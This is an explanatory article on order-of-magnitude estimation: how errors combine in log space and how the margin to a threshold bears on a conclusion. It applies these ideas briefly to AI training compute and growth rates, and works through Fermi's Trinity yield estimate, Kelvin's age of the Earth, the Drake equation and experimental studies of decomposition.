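# Order-of-magnitude estimates as evidence about AI compute trends and capability thresholds

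## What an order-of-magnitude estimate is and how its errors add up

An order-of-magnitude estimate is an approximate value for a quantity, meant to be right to about the nearest power of ten. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2. Scientists and engineers use such estimates to check a calculation or to decide whether a careful one is worthwhile. Much of the argument about the future of artificial intelligence also rests on them. Developers often keep secret how much computation went into a model. Nobody has measured how much computation a machine as capable as a person would need, and nobody knows how long the growth in computation can continue. People have offered figures for each of these that they trust only to within a factor of ten or so, and have used them to draw conclusions about law, timing and risk.

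In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe order-of-magnitude reasoning as the use of approximate data and approximate calculations to estimate values that are otherwise hard to obtain. Sometimes the formula is already known, as in their example of sunlight. The Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the Earth is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres away, so spreading that power over a sphere of that radius gives about 1,400 watts per square metre. The calculation leaves out the atmosphere, which removes roughly a quarter of the light before it reaches the ground. Losing a quarter changes the result by only about 0.12 of an order of magnitude, which is too little to matter in an estimate this coarse.

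More often there is no formula, and the estimator has to build one. A Fermi estimate does this by splitting a quantity into factors (decomposition), guessing each one and multiplying them. *Critique of Hirsch's Citation Index* (Yong, 2014) illustrates the method by estimating the number of McDonald's restaurants in the United States. Champaign County, Illinois, has 10 of them and about 200,000 inhabitants. The country has about 300 million inhabitants, 1,500 times as many, so if restaurants scale with population, there should be 10 × 1,500 = 15,000. The actual count in 2012 was 14,157.

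The whole estimate depends on the assumption about scaling, which Yong acknowledges is not really correct. It happens to be good enough for McDonald's, but the same reasoning predicts that Whole Foods, a supermarket chain with no branch in the county, has no branches in the whole country.

### Working in logarithms

The natural measure of error for such an estimate is the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. For the McDonald's estimate, it is 1.06. An estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low have the same error ratio, whereas subtraction would make the first look far worse. The base-10 logarithm of the ratio gives the error in orders of magnitude, so a factor of 2 is 0.30 orders of magnitude and a factor of 10 is exactly 1.

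The choice of scale changes the estimate as well as how its error is described. Luke Muehlhauser's *Fermi Estimates*, a practical guide to the method, gives the example of estimating how long the average 15-year-old watches television each day, knowing only that the answer lies between 2 and 400 minutes. The ordinary average of the bounds is 201 minutes, which is within a factor of 2 of the upper bound but about a hundred times the lower one. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the bounds, is about 28 minutes. It is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, so it differs from each bound by the same factor. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Estimates and Fermi Calculations* uses the geometric mean to estimate the average depth of the oceans. The depth is commonly more than 1 kilometre and at most about 10, so the chapter uses 3. Multiplying this by the Earth's surface area and the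 density of water gives about 9 × 10²⁰ kilograms of seawater, compared with a published figure of 1.4 × 10²¹.

Bounds also provide a measure of error. A textbook from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) advises estimators to choose a low and a high value, instead of a best guess, such that they would be mildly surprised if the truth fell outside that range. The book takes this to mean a probability of about two thirds that the truth lies inside, and it models the belief as a normal (bell-shaped) curve on a logarithmic scale. Half the width of the range on that scale is then one standard deviation. From here on, "typically off by a factor of 2" means a standard deviation of 0.30 orders of magnitude. Whether people's ranges contain the truth two thirds of the time has to be tested by experiment.

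### How the errors of the factors combine

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If an estimate is a product of factors, its log error is simply the sum of the log errors of the factors, some positive and some negative. How large that sum tends to be depends on whether the errors move together. Write σᵢ for the typical error of factor i, in orders of magnitude, and ρᵢⱼ for the correlation between the errors of factors i and j, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. The typical error σ of the product follows from

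σ² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) + 2 × (the sum of ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ over every pair of factors)

If the errors are independent, the second part is zero and σ is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²). If every correlation is 1, σ is the sum σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ.

An estimate of the United Kingdom's land area shows how independent errors combine. The MIT textbook starts with a gut range of 10⁴ to 10⁷ square kilometres, a factor of 1,000. It then approximates the country as a rectangle 310 kilometres wide, to within a factor of 1.3, and 800 kilometres high, to within a factor of 1.2. These errors of 0.11 and 0.08 orders of magnitude combine to 0.14, or a factor of about 1.4, around an estimate of 250,000 square kilometres. The true area is 243,610. Some of that closeness is luck, because the stated error implies only about a 7 percent chance of landing so near.

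Suppose an estimate multiplies five quantities, each typically off by a factor of 2, or 0.301 orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent, the total error is typically √5 × 0.301 = 0.67 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4.7. If they all point the same way, it is 5 × 0.301 = 1.51 orders of magnitude, a factor of 32. Real cases usually fall between the two.

| Correlation between each pair of errors | Typical error of the product (OOM) | The same as a factor |
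|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 32 |

Even a correlation of 0.2, which few people would notice in their own guesses, takes the error from 4.7 times to 8.

The usual case for decomposition depends on errors cancelling more than its advocates tend to admit. *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2008) explains the benefit with a simple model in which people miss the exponent of a number by a third of its size. Someone who guesses a true value of 10¹² directly will say 10⁸ or 10¹⁶, a miss of four orders of magnitude. Someone who splits it into 16 equal factors of 10^0.75 will guess each as 10^0.5 or 10¹, with equal chance. Four random runs in the notes give products between 10^10.5 and 10¹³, and the formula above puts the typical miss at √16 × 0.25, or one order of magnitude. If all 16 guesses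 err in the same direction, however, the total miss is 16 × 0.25 = 4 orders of magnitude, the same as for the single guess, so in this model the whole benefit comes from errors that cancel.

A shared error pushes several factors, or several separate estimates, in the same direction. It can come from a common source, a common assumption or the habits of the person guessing. If a laboratory checks ten resistors against one faulty standard, all ten carry the same error, and connecting them in series adds the ten errors together. A shared error also arises when a factor enters a formula twice. The distance to the Sun is squared in the sunlight calculation, so its log error counts double. Division can cancel a shared error. If one mistaken assumption triples the estimates for two different models, the ratio between them is still right even though both estimates are wrong.

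Independence is no protection, however, against one very bad factor. Muehlhauser tried to estimate how many new passenger cars Americans buy in a year by multiplying:

- 15 cars a month per dealership
- 12 months
- 7.5 dealerships per town of 10,000 people or more
- 300 such towns per county
- 2,500 counties

The product is about a billion. The actual figure for 2009 was 5.5 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about 180. Most of the error comes from the number of towns. At 300 per county, 2,500 counties would have 750,000 towns, holding at least 7.5 billion people. The country had 300 million, so the number per county cannot have been above 12. Muehlhauser had used 300 as the midpoint between 10 and 5,000, and errors in the other factors could not plausibly have offset this one.

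He rejected the answer at once, because 300 million people do not buy a billion cars a year. He then started from the population, assumed that a third of Americans own a car and that one owner in twenty buys a new one each year, and got 5 million. Decomposing the same quantity in two ways is a useful check, provided that the two decompositions do not use the same inputs.

Muehlhauser also lists two ways an estimate can fail even when its inputs are guessed well. The model may be wrong, as with Whole Foods, or the quantity may not scale in proportion. Thirty motorcycles on a highway carry thirty people at full speed, but ten thousand end up in a traffic jam. The error formula covers neither failure, because it assumes the model is right and measures only the uncertainty in the inputs. Its σ is therefore best read as a minimum.

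### Margin

A large error need not matter. What counts is how it compares with the margin, which is the distance, in orders of magnitude, between an estimate and the value at which the conclusion would change. If the margin is m and the typical error is σ, and if the log errors follow a normal curve, then the probability that the true value lies on the same side of the threshold as the estimate is

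P = Φ(m / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below the given point. A margin of half the error gives 69 percent, a margin equal to the error 84 percent, and a margin of twice the error 98 percent. With no margin the estimate says nothing about which side the truth is on, and P is 50 percent.

The 2008 notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contain a problem of this type. A burglar in a bank vault can carry only so much weight and must choose between gold and banknotes. A banknote has a volume of about 1 cubic centimetre and, being made of something like wood, a mass of about 1 gram. Gold, at the price of $800 an ounce used in the notes, is worth about $30 a gram. The answer in the notes is to take the $100 bills and leave the $20 bills. Per gram, $100 bills are worth more than gold by 0.52 orders of magnitude, while $20 bills are worth less by only 0.18. If the comparison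 is typically off by a factor of 2, the advice to take the $100 bills has a 96 percent chance of being right, and the advice to leave the $20 bills has a 72 percent chance. The first figure drops to 78 percent if the typical error is a factor of 4.7, as for the five independent factors above, and to 64 percent if it is a factor of 32.

The rule makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that errors follow a normal curve. The 2014 textbook from MIT OpenCourseWare warns that the curve's tails are too thin, which expresses too much confidence that the estimate contains no huge mistake. For example, the rule gives 99.9 percent for a margin of three times the error, but the last decimal is not believable. The second assumption is that nothing was known before the estimate, so every value on the logarithmic scale was equally likely. This is rarely true. Suppose an estimate lies half an order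 of magnitude above a threshold, with an error of the same size. The rule gives an 84 percent probability that the true value is above the threshold. If equally reliable and independent earlier evidence pointed to a value half an order of magnitude below the threshold, the two average out at the threshold itself, and the probability falls to 50 percent.

### Compute and its growth

In AI, the quantity being estimated is usually computation, or "compute". It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is a product of several factors. For example, ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation (the share of peak speed that the training run achieves), perform about 3.5 ×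 10²⁵ FLOP. When the developer publishes none of these factors, outsiders have to estimate them. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or proposal imposes duties, and the margin rule applies to it directly.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a fixed result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years after the reference year has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the old methods would have needed to reach the same result.

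Writers on AI state growth as a yearly factor, as orders of magnitude a year, or as a doubling time, and these are easy to confuse. A yearly growth factor g equals log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 / log₁₀ g, or about 3.6 divided by the orders of magnitude a year.

| Growth factor per year | OOM per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 12 |
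| 3 | 0.48 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 3.3 |

Growth factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. If training compute grew by a factor of 4 a year (about 0.60 orders of magnitude) and algorithmic progress were a factor of 3 (about 0.48), effective compute would grow by a factor of 12 (about 1.08). The same conversion works for any quantity that grows at a steady rate, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

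Shared error does the most damage in projections of growth. If a forecaster assumes growth of 4 times a year when the true rate is 3, the projection is too high by only 0.12 orders of magnitude after the first year. But the same error recurs every year in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of canceling, and after eight years the projection is ten times too high.

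## When a rough number can justify a conclusion: three cases from science

The margin rule depends on the estimator using the right model and knowing roughly how wrong the inputs might be. Enrico Fermi had the right physics when he estimated the power of the first nuclear explosion from how far the blast moved scraps of paper. Lord Kelvin had much better measurements when he calculated the age of the Earth, but his model of how heat moves inside it was wrong. Astronomers estimating the number of civilisations in our galaxy have often multiplied wild guesses as if they were certain.

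### Fermi's scraps of paper

The United States exploded the first nuclear bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Fermi, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, watched from about 16 kilometres away. In *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, he describes dropping small pieces of paper from about six feet as the air blast arrived, some 40 seconds after the explosion. The blast shifted them by about 2½ metres, and from this he estimated that the explosion was equal to 10,000 tons (10 kilotons) of TNT.

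Fermi did not explain how he got from metres to kilotons. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, reconstructs a calculation that he could have made:

1. So far from the explosion, the blast is almost a sound wave. The part that pushes outwards is about 500 metres thick and moves at 340 metres per second, so it takes about 1.5 seconds to pass.
2. Air that travels 2.5 metres in that time, slowing steadily to a stop, must start at about 3.4 metres per second.
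3. A blast wave with that air speed, spread over a hemisphere 16 kilometres in radius, carries about 1.5 kilotons of energy.
4. Most of the explosion's energy has gone elsewhere by then, chiefly into heating the air. Theory known at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, implies that about 15 percent remains in the blast, and 1.5 / 0.15 = 10 kilotons.

The last step is the weakest. An early computer calculation, included in a 1947 Los Alamos report, put the remaining share at only about 1.6 percent. With that figure, Fermi would have estimated about 90 kilotons. Katz suspects a numerical flaw in the computer calculation, and thinks Fermi either did not know of the result or wisely preferred the theory. Fermi's estimate also depends on the square of the paper's drift, so overestimating the drift by 20 percent would have raised the estimate by 44 percent.

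Estimates of the true yield have risen since. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) reports that the official figure was 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 from 1963, and that a recent analysis of glass from the test site gave 24.8 ± 2. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives 21 kilotons as the Department of Energy's official figure and calls 24.8 unofficial. Fermi's estimate of 10 kilotons was therefore too low by a factor of 2.1 or 2.5, which is 0.32 or 0.39 orders of magnitude. Part of the difference is energy that left as radiation instead of entering the blast, which is why Katz treats the 10 kilotons as a lower bound.

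An error of this size did no harm because the question was coarse. Before the test, Hutterer writes, scientists' predictions ran from less than 1 kiloton to 45, and some wondered whether the bomb would work at all. In *Initial Report by Sir James Chadwick* (1945), written on the day of the test, Chadwick, a senior British physicist on the project, judged from the brightness of the fireball that the yield was more than 1,000 tons and possibly several thousand, which he called completely successful. Fermi's figure was ten times the 1,000-ton mark. If his method was typically off by a factor of 3, the margin rule gives a 98 percent chance that the yield exceeded 1,000 tons. Even the mistaken 90 kilotons would have led to the same conclusion. But if the question had been whether the yield exceeded 15 kilotons, Fermi's estimate would have led to the wrong answer.

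### Kelvin's age of the Earth

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* in 1862. He supposed that the Earth had started out molten, had solidified at a uniform high temperature, and had been losing heat by conduction through solid rock ever since. Under these assumptions the cooled outer layer grows thicker with time, and the temperature rises less and less steeply with depth. The steepness measured today therefore gives the age:

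t = T² / (πκG²)

Here T is the starting temperature relative to the surface, G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth near the surface, and κ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how readily heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took 7,000 °F (about 3,900 °C) for T and 1 °F per 50 feet (about 36 °C per kilometre) for G. With a diffusivity of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, the formula gives about 100 million years, close to Kelvin's own figure of 98 million. Because the formula squares T, raising T to 10,000 °F doubles the age to 200 million years.

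Measurements of G, the rate at which temperature rises with depth, ranged from 1/110 to 1/15 of a degree per foot, and nobody knew how well very hot rock conducts heat. Kelvin therefore allowed "very wide limits" of 20 million to 400 million years for the Earth's age.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, 46 times Kelvin's main estimate and 11 times his upper limit. Inaccurate measurements did not cause the error. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) reports that the same calculation with modern values still gives only 24 to 96 million years.

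John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the real mistake and published it in *Nature* in 1895. He suggested that heat might move much more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, for instance because the interior is partly fluid and circulates (convection). The interior would then keep supplying heat to the crust, so the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface would last far longer. Perry found that with a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a perfectly mixed interior, the measured values of G fitted any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

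Kelvin had reasons for assuming a solid Earth. The tides showed that the planet is extremely rigid. Experiments also suggested that molten rock shrinks by about 20 percent when it freezes, so an early crust would have broken up and sunk until the interior was nearly solid. Perry answered that rock can be rigid over short periods and still flow over a billion years. Modern calculations of convection in the Earth's mantle support his view.

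Including the heat that radioactivity produces inside the Earth would hardly have changed Kelvin's estimate of its age, although many people still believe he went wrong because he did not know about radioactivity. The American Scientist article explains that in 100 million years conduction can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so, which is about 5 percent of the mantle by volume, so only the radioactive heat from that layer needs to be added to his calculation.

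The rest of the dispute shows the difference between wrong inputs and a wrong model. Perry had also tried a version in which rock conducts better as it gets hotter, and he worked out the mathematics in a follow-up letter, *On the Age of the Earth*. Kelvin's reply, *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, concentrated on this version. He cited experiments in which hot rock conducted no better than cool rock, and often worse, but did not address convection. He also accepted better data on the melting point of rock, which lowered his estimate. *On the Age of the World*, an article in a geological journal, reports that by March 1895 he had come down to about 24 million years, the figure of the American geologist Clarence King. His estimate had been 46 times too low, and with the better inputs it was almost 190 times too low.

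Kelvin's range covered only his uncertainty about the inputs. If the range is read as one standard deviation either side of the middle, the typical error is 0.65 orders of magnitude, and the margin rule gives a 94 percent chance that the Earth is less than a billion years old. The range did not allow for heat moving other than by conduction, so more careful work on temperatures and conductivities would not have exposed the problem.

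His case was stronger against geologists who allowed the Earth almost unlimited time. In his 1897 lecture *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, he quotes his 1865 argument that, at the present rate, the Earth would lose more than enough heat in 20 billion years to melt a mass of rock as large as the whole planet. Some geologists had assumed that conditions had stayed much the same for trillions of years, at least fifty times longer. His argument doesn't depend on how heat moves inside the Earth. It assumes only that the Earth's supply of heat is finite. Radioactive decay supplies about half of the present outflow, which weakens the limit but does not come close to allowing trillions of years. By the end of the century, geologists had accepted that the Earth has a finite age.

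### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake proposed a formula for the number of civilisations in our galaxy that humans could detect. Efthimiou and Llewellyn, in *Cinema, Fermi Problems, & General Education*, present his question to students as a Fermi problem. The usual formula has seven factors:

N = R · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The fraction of those planets where life begins is f_l, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence is f_i, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable is f_c. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

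Many published guesses make N large, yet nobody has found any sign of another civilisation. This conflict is the Fermi paradox, named after a question Fermi asked colleagues in 1950, "Where are they?" In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the conflict comes from multiplying a single guess for each factor as if each guess were certain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates this with a toy example. Suppose the chance that a given star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from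 its range, the galaxy is empty in 21.45 percent of cases.

The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a few draws with very high products pull it up, and the median is only about 9. On a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty in each factor is 0.43 orders of magnitude, so the uncertainties in nine independent factors combine to √9 × 0.43 = 1.3 orders of magnitude. The median is less than one order of magnitude above 1, so the margin is smaller than the uncertainty. The margin rule gives about a 23 percent chance that the expected number is below 1, close to the simulated share of empty galaxies.

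Sandberg and colleagues then turned to the real equation. Published values of N range from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁸, and 64 percent of them are above 100. The team repeatedly picked a published value at random for each factor and multiplied the values together. The results had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30 percent fell below 1. When they instead used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, they found a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32 and a 52 percent chance that N is below 1.

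Uncertainty about the chance that life begins is enough to produce most of this effect. With every other factor at its most optimistic published value, Sandberg and colleagues still find a 41 percent chance that N is below 1. Their estimate of the rate at which life begins has a median of one origin per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They give chemical reasons for this spread. The rate of a chance process can fall exponentially with the size of the molecule it has to produce, so modest uncertainty about the size makes the rate extremely uncertain. The volume of suitable material on a young planet is also uncertain by 20 orders of magnitude or more.

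The spread of 50 orders of magnitude is open to challenge, and the result depends on it. In the optimistic case, N drops below 1 only if life is about 11 orders of magnitude rarer than the median. With a spread of 50, that is only 0.23 standard deviations below the median, which gives the 41 percent. If the spread were 5, the probability would fall to about 1 percent, and the paradox would return for anyone who accepted the optimistic values. The 30 percent from published values avoids this judgement, although the people who chose those values may share the same habits of guessing.

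### Agreement between methods

One way to support a rough estimate is to reach it by a second method. The population biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a result deserves more trust if several models, each with different simplifications, lead to it. In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt extended this idea, known as robustness, to measurement and detection. He also warned that agreement can be misleading when the methods share an assumption that nobody has noticed.

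Averaging three independent estimates, each typically off by 0.5 orders of magnitude, reduces the typical error to 0.5 / √3 = 0.29. If all three also share an error of 0.5, the error of the average is 0.58, and adding more methods that share this error cannot reduce it below 0.5.

At Trinity, Chadwick judged the explosion by the brightness of the fireball, Fermi by the movement of air, and the radiochemists by the fission products left in the ground. These methods rely on different physics, and all pointed to a successful test. Kelvin's estimate also agreed with one reached by a different method. He had calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than about 100 million years, and the geologist John Phillips had estimated from the thickness of the rock layers that the oldest were about 96 million years old. King, whom Kelvin quoted with approval, wrote that the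 match between the ages of Sun and Earth "certainly strengthens the physical case".

Kelvin's estimates of the ages of the Sun and the Earth were both far too low. His solar calculation left out nuclear fusion and his calculation for the Earth left out convection, and each omission made the estimate too short. Both calculations shared the error of setting a limit on age by counting only the processes that physicists already knew about. Listing each method's inputs would not have revealed this error.

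### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

An estimate also has to be weighed against what was already known. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should combine each rough calculation of a charity's impact with a prior, a belief about how effective charities usually are, rather than take the calculation at face value. The rougher the calculation, he argued, the closer the result should stay to the prior.

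If both the prior and the errors follow normal curves on a logarithmic scale, the estimate gets the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the spread of the prior and σ the typical error of the estimate, both in orders of magnitude. The prior gets the rest. With a prior spread of 1 and an estimate error of 1.5, w is 1 / (1 + 2.25), or about 31 percent. Suppose the prior is centred on 1,000 and the estimate is 1,000,000, three orders of magnitude higher. The combined value is only 0.92 orders of magnitude above the prior, at about 8,400.

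For Trinity the adjustment is small. If we take the predictions of 1 to 45 kilotons as spanning one standard deviation either side of the prior's centre, and Fermi's error as a factor of 3, his estimate gets 75 percent of the weight. The adjustment then lowers it from 10 kilotons to about 9.

The usual reply to Karnofsky is that a prior may be no better founded than the estimate it corrects, and Kelvin's case is an example. The geologist Andrew Ramsay told him in 1867 that geological history could have lasted 10 billion years, but could give no limit and no calculation. A prior centred on 10 billion years, with a spread of one order of magnitude, would have raised Kelvin's estimate from 98 million years to about 390 million. A prior with the same spread, centred on the 20 million years that physicists later allowed for the Sun's age, would have lowered it to about 60 million. The geologists'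 prior was better, but Kelvin could not have learned that from the formula, and he thought the physicists' figure was much better supported.

The difficulty is worse for the origin of life, because Earth is the only known example. Karnofsky's advice works best where there are many past cases to learn from, as with charities. Where there are few, it is sensible to try several defensible priors and check whether the conclusion holds under all of them.

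### When the number can carry the conclusion

A rough estimate can justify a conclusion if its model is right, its margin is larger than its error, and neither its factors nor the methods that support it share a large error. The margin is the easiest of these to check because it takes only arithmetic. It is also the least useful by itself, because doubt about the model limits confidence in the conclusion however large the margin is.

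Suppose there is a probability q that the model is wrong, and that a wrong model is no better than a coin toss at telling which side of the threshold the truth lies on. The probability that the conclusion is right is then

(1 − q) × P + q / 2

where P is the figure from the margin rule. If Kelvin had allowed a one in three chance that heat moved through the Earth in some way he had not considered, his 94 percent would have dropped to 79 percent. Even an enormous margin could not have taken it above 83. To do better he would have needed evidence about the interior of the Earth, or a way of dating rocks that did not depend on heat at all. Radiometric dating, which uses the decay of radioactive elements, eventually provided one.

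## How accurate rough estimates are in experiments

Fermi's and Kelvin's estimates are famous partly because of their outcomes, so they cannot show how often rough estimates go wrong. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured this by asking many people to estimate quantities with known values, such as the size of the world's wheat harvest. More recently, they have asked language models similar questions. The experiments test the claims that a Fermi estimate, which breaks a quantity into factors, is more accurate than a direct guess and that the errors in the factors largely cancel.

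### Direct guesses against decomposition

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people recruited through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to guess quantities directly or to estimate components the researchers had chosen. They predicted that decomposition would help with large, unfamiliar numbers, for which people have little intuition and may guess too low. The table gives the geometric mean of the individual error ratios for each of the ten quantities, which concern the United States unless stated otherwise.

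| Quantity | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct guess | Error ratio, decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Land area (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
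| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Auto accidents a year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest (bushels a year) | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition did better on five of the six large quantities. Most of the gain came from auto accidents, land area and wheat. The improvements for shoes and trousers and the loss for *TV Guide* were all small enough to be due to chance.

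MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as about 20-fold, a figure they got by subtracting one error ratio from the other for each problem and taking the median. The gain is smaller on a logarithmic scale, where the average error on the six problems fell from 1.43 orders of magnitude (a factor of 27) to 0.76 (a factor of 5.8), a 4.7-fold improvement.

The average error ratio of 1.9 for auto accidents also looks too low. According to the same paper, a quarter of the decomposed estimates were about 1.2 million or lower, which is too low by a factor of at least 20. Those estimates alone would push the average above 2, even if all the others were exactly right. Decomposition still helped a great deal on this problem, but probably less than the table implies.

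Decomposition often made estimates of the smaller quantities worse. The error for Argentine immigrants rose from a factor of about 5 to a factor of 47, and the error for bank failures nearly doubled, although that increase could be chance. Both decompositions started from the population of the United States, so people had to work from a number in the hundreds of millions to an answer in the thousands. In the immigrants problem, the median estimate of the population was off by a factor of 2, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. The final answers were off by 1.67 orders of magnitude, so most of the error must have come from the other components.

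Over all ten problems, ordinary people working from memory were wrong by an average factor of about 12 when they guessed directly and 6 when they used decomposition. A factor of 6 is still most of an order of magnitude.

### Two earlier experiments and the conditions for success

MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two earlier experiments, one that Armstrong published with two colleagues in 1975 and one that MacGregor published with two others in 1988. They sorted the problems by the size of the answer and by how uncertain people were about it.

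| Problems | Number | Error ratio, direct guess | Error ratio, decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, large and uncertain | 6 | 99.3 | 3.0 |
| 1975, large and uncertain | 3 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| 1988, smaller, with close agreement | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1975, smaller | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

The six large quantities from 1988 included gasoline, cigarettes and imported cars. The five smaller ones included the numbers of physicians and marriages, which people could guess directly to within a factor of 2.

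A misprint in the 1975 paper shows how poor people's feel for large numbers is. One of the paper's problems was about the number of cards that listeners had sent to a Philadelphia radio station. The correct figure was 66.5 million, but the paper printed 66.5 billion, and later writers cited that figure without noticing that it was a thousand times too high.

Before reanalysing these experiments, MacGregor and Armstrong set out three conditions that favour decomposition: the quantity is hard to estimate directly, people know the parts better than the whole, and the errors in the parts are not strongly positively correlated.

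The formula for combining errors explains the first two conditions. Suppose a direct guess is typically off by a factor of 27, and the estimator splits the quantity into four equally uncertain parts. If the errors are independent, the product is more accurate than the guess as long as each part is typically off by less than a factor of 5.2. If the errors all point the same way, the limit is 2.3. When a direct guess is typically off by only a factor of 1.8, the limits fall to 1.35 and 1.16, and few people can estimate four parts that well.

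In six of their ten problems, MacGregor and Armstrong compared the spread of people's estimates of the parts with the spread of their estimates of the whole. The parts were easier to estimate in the problems about the coin, the presidents and the wheat harvest. Decomposition improved the answers about the coin and the wheat harvest and made almost no difference to those about the presidents. In each of the other three problems, where the parts were no easier to estimate, decomposition made the answers worse.

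They advise testing a question on about 20 people and considering decomposition if the upper estimates have seven or more digits. The cut-off is arbitrary. They first set it at more than seven digits and changed it after looking at the earlier experiments, and the land area of the United States counts as large only under the revised rule. Without it, the gain on the large quantities falls from 4.7 times to 3.5. They acknowledge that the number of digits also depends on the unit, since a distance in inches has more digits than the same distance in miles. The more useful test is whether people know the parts better than the whole, because that does not depend on the unit.

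### What later studies add

*Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) gives the most favourable summary of the evidence on decomposition. It reviews 17 papers, and in the nine that measured the size of the effect, decomposition reduced error by 35 percent on average, which is less than 0.2 orders of magnitude. The average also includes cases where forecasters added up segments, such as air travel at each airport, instead of multiplying factors, and errors combine differently in sums than in products.

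For multiplication alone, they cite a 2001 review by MacGregor of three experiments with 31 highly uncertain problems. Decomposition reduced the median error ratio by 36, 50 and 67 percent. This evidence probably overlaps with the experiments above, because the review and the 1988 study both use the example of mail handled by the Postal Service. Armstrong also co-wrote the 1975 and 1994 papers, so his review is not an independent assessment of them.

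Armstrong and colleagues also describe an experiment by Magne Jørgensen in which seven teams estimated software projects by adding up the parts. Their errors were 49 percent smaller than those of direct estimates. Two other teams recalled the details of similar past projects, and their errors were 54 percent smaller than those of the teams that added up parts. Two teams is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a good precedent can produce a more accurate estimate than a careful breakdown.

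Tests on forecasts of real events are scarcer. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* cites a finding that only a few studies have compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group that forecast the whole directly. In two of these studies it describes, forecasters extrapolated a data series. In one, they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random component separately. In the other, they separately estimated the effects of several special events that had disturbed the series. Decomposition improved accuracy in both, but neither task involved multiplying uncertain quantities.

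In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), Gomez, Rios and colleagues tested decomposition on forecasts of other people's decisions. In April 2019 they asked 96 participants in Spain three questions about the next 30 days: whether Theresa May would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. Participants first estimated each probability directly. They then estimated the chance of success the person would need in order to act, and the chance the person actually had.

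The researchers combined b and c in four ways. The simplest rule, which predicts with certainty that the person will act if c is greater than b, did worse than the direct judgements. Three softer rules, including c / (c + b), did better. Even so, about half of the forecasts from each rule scored worse than a flat 50 percent forecast.

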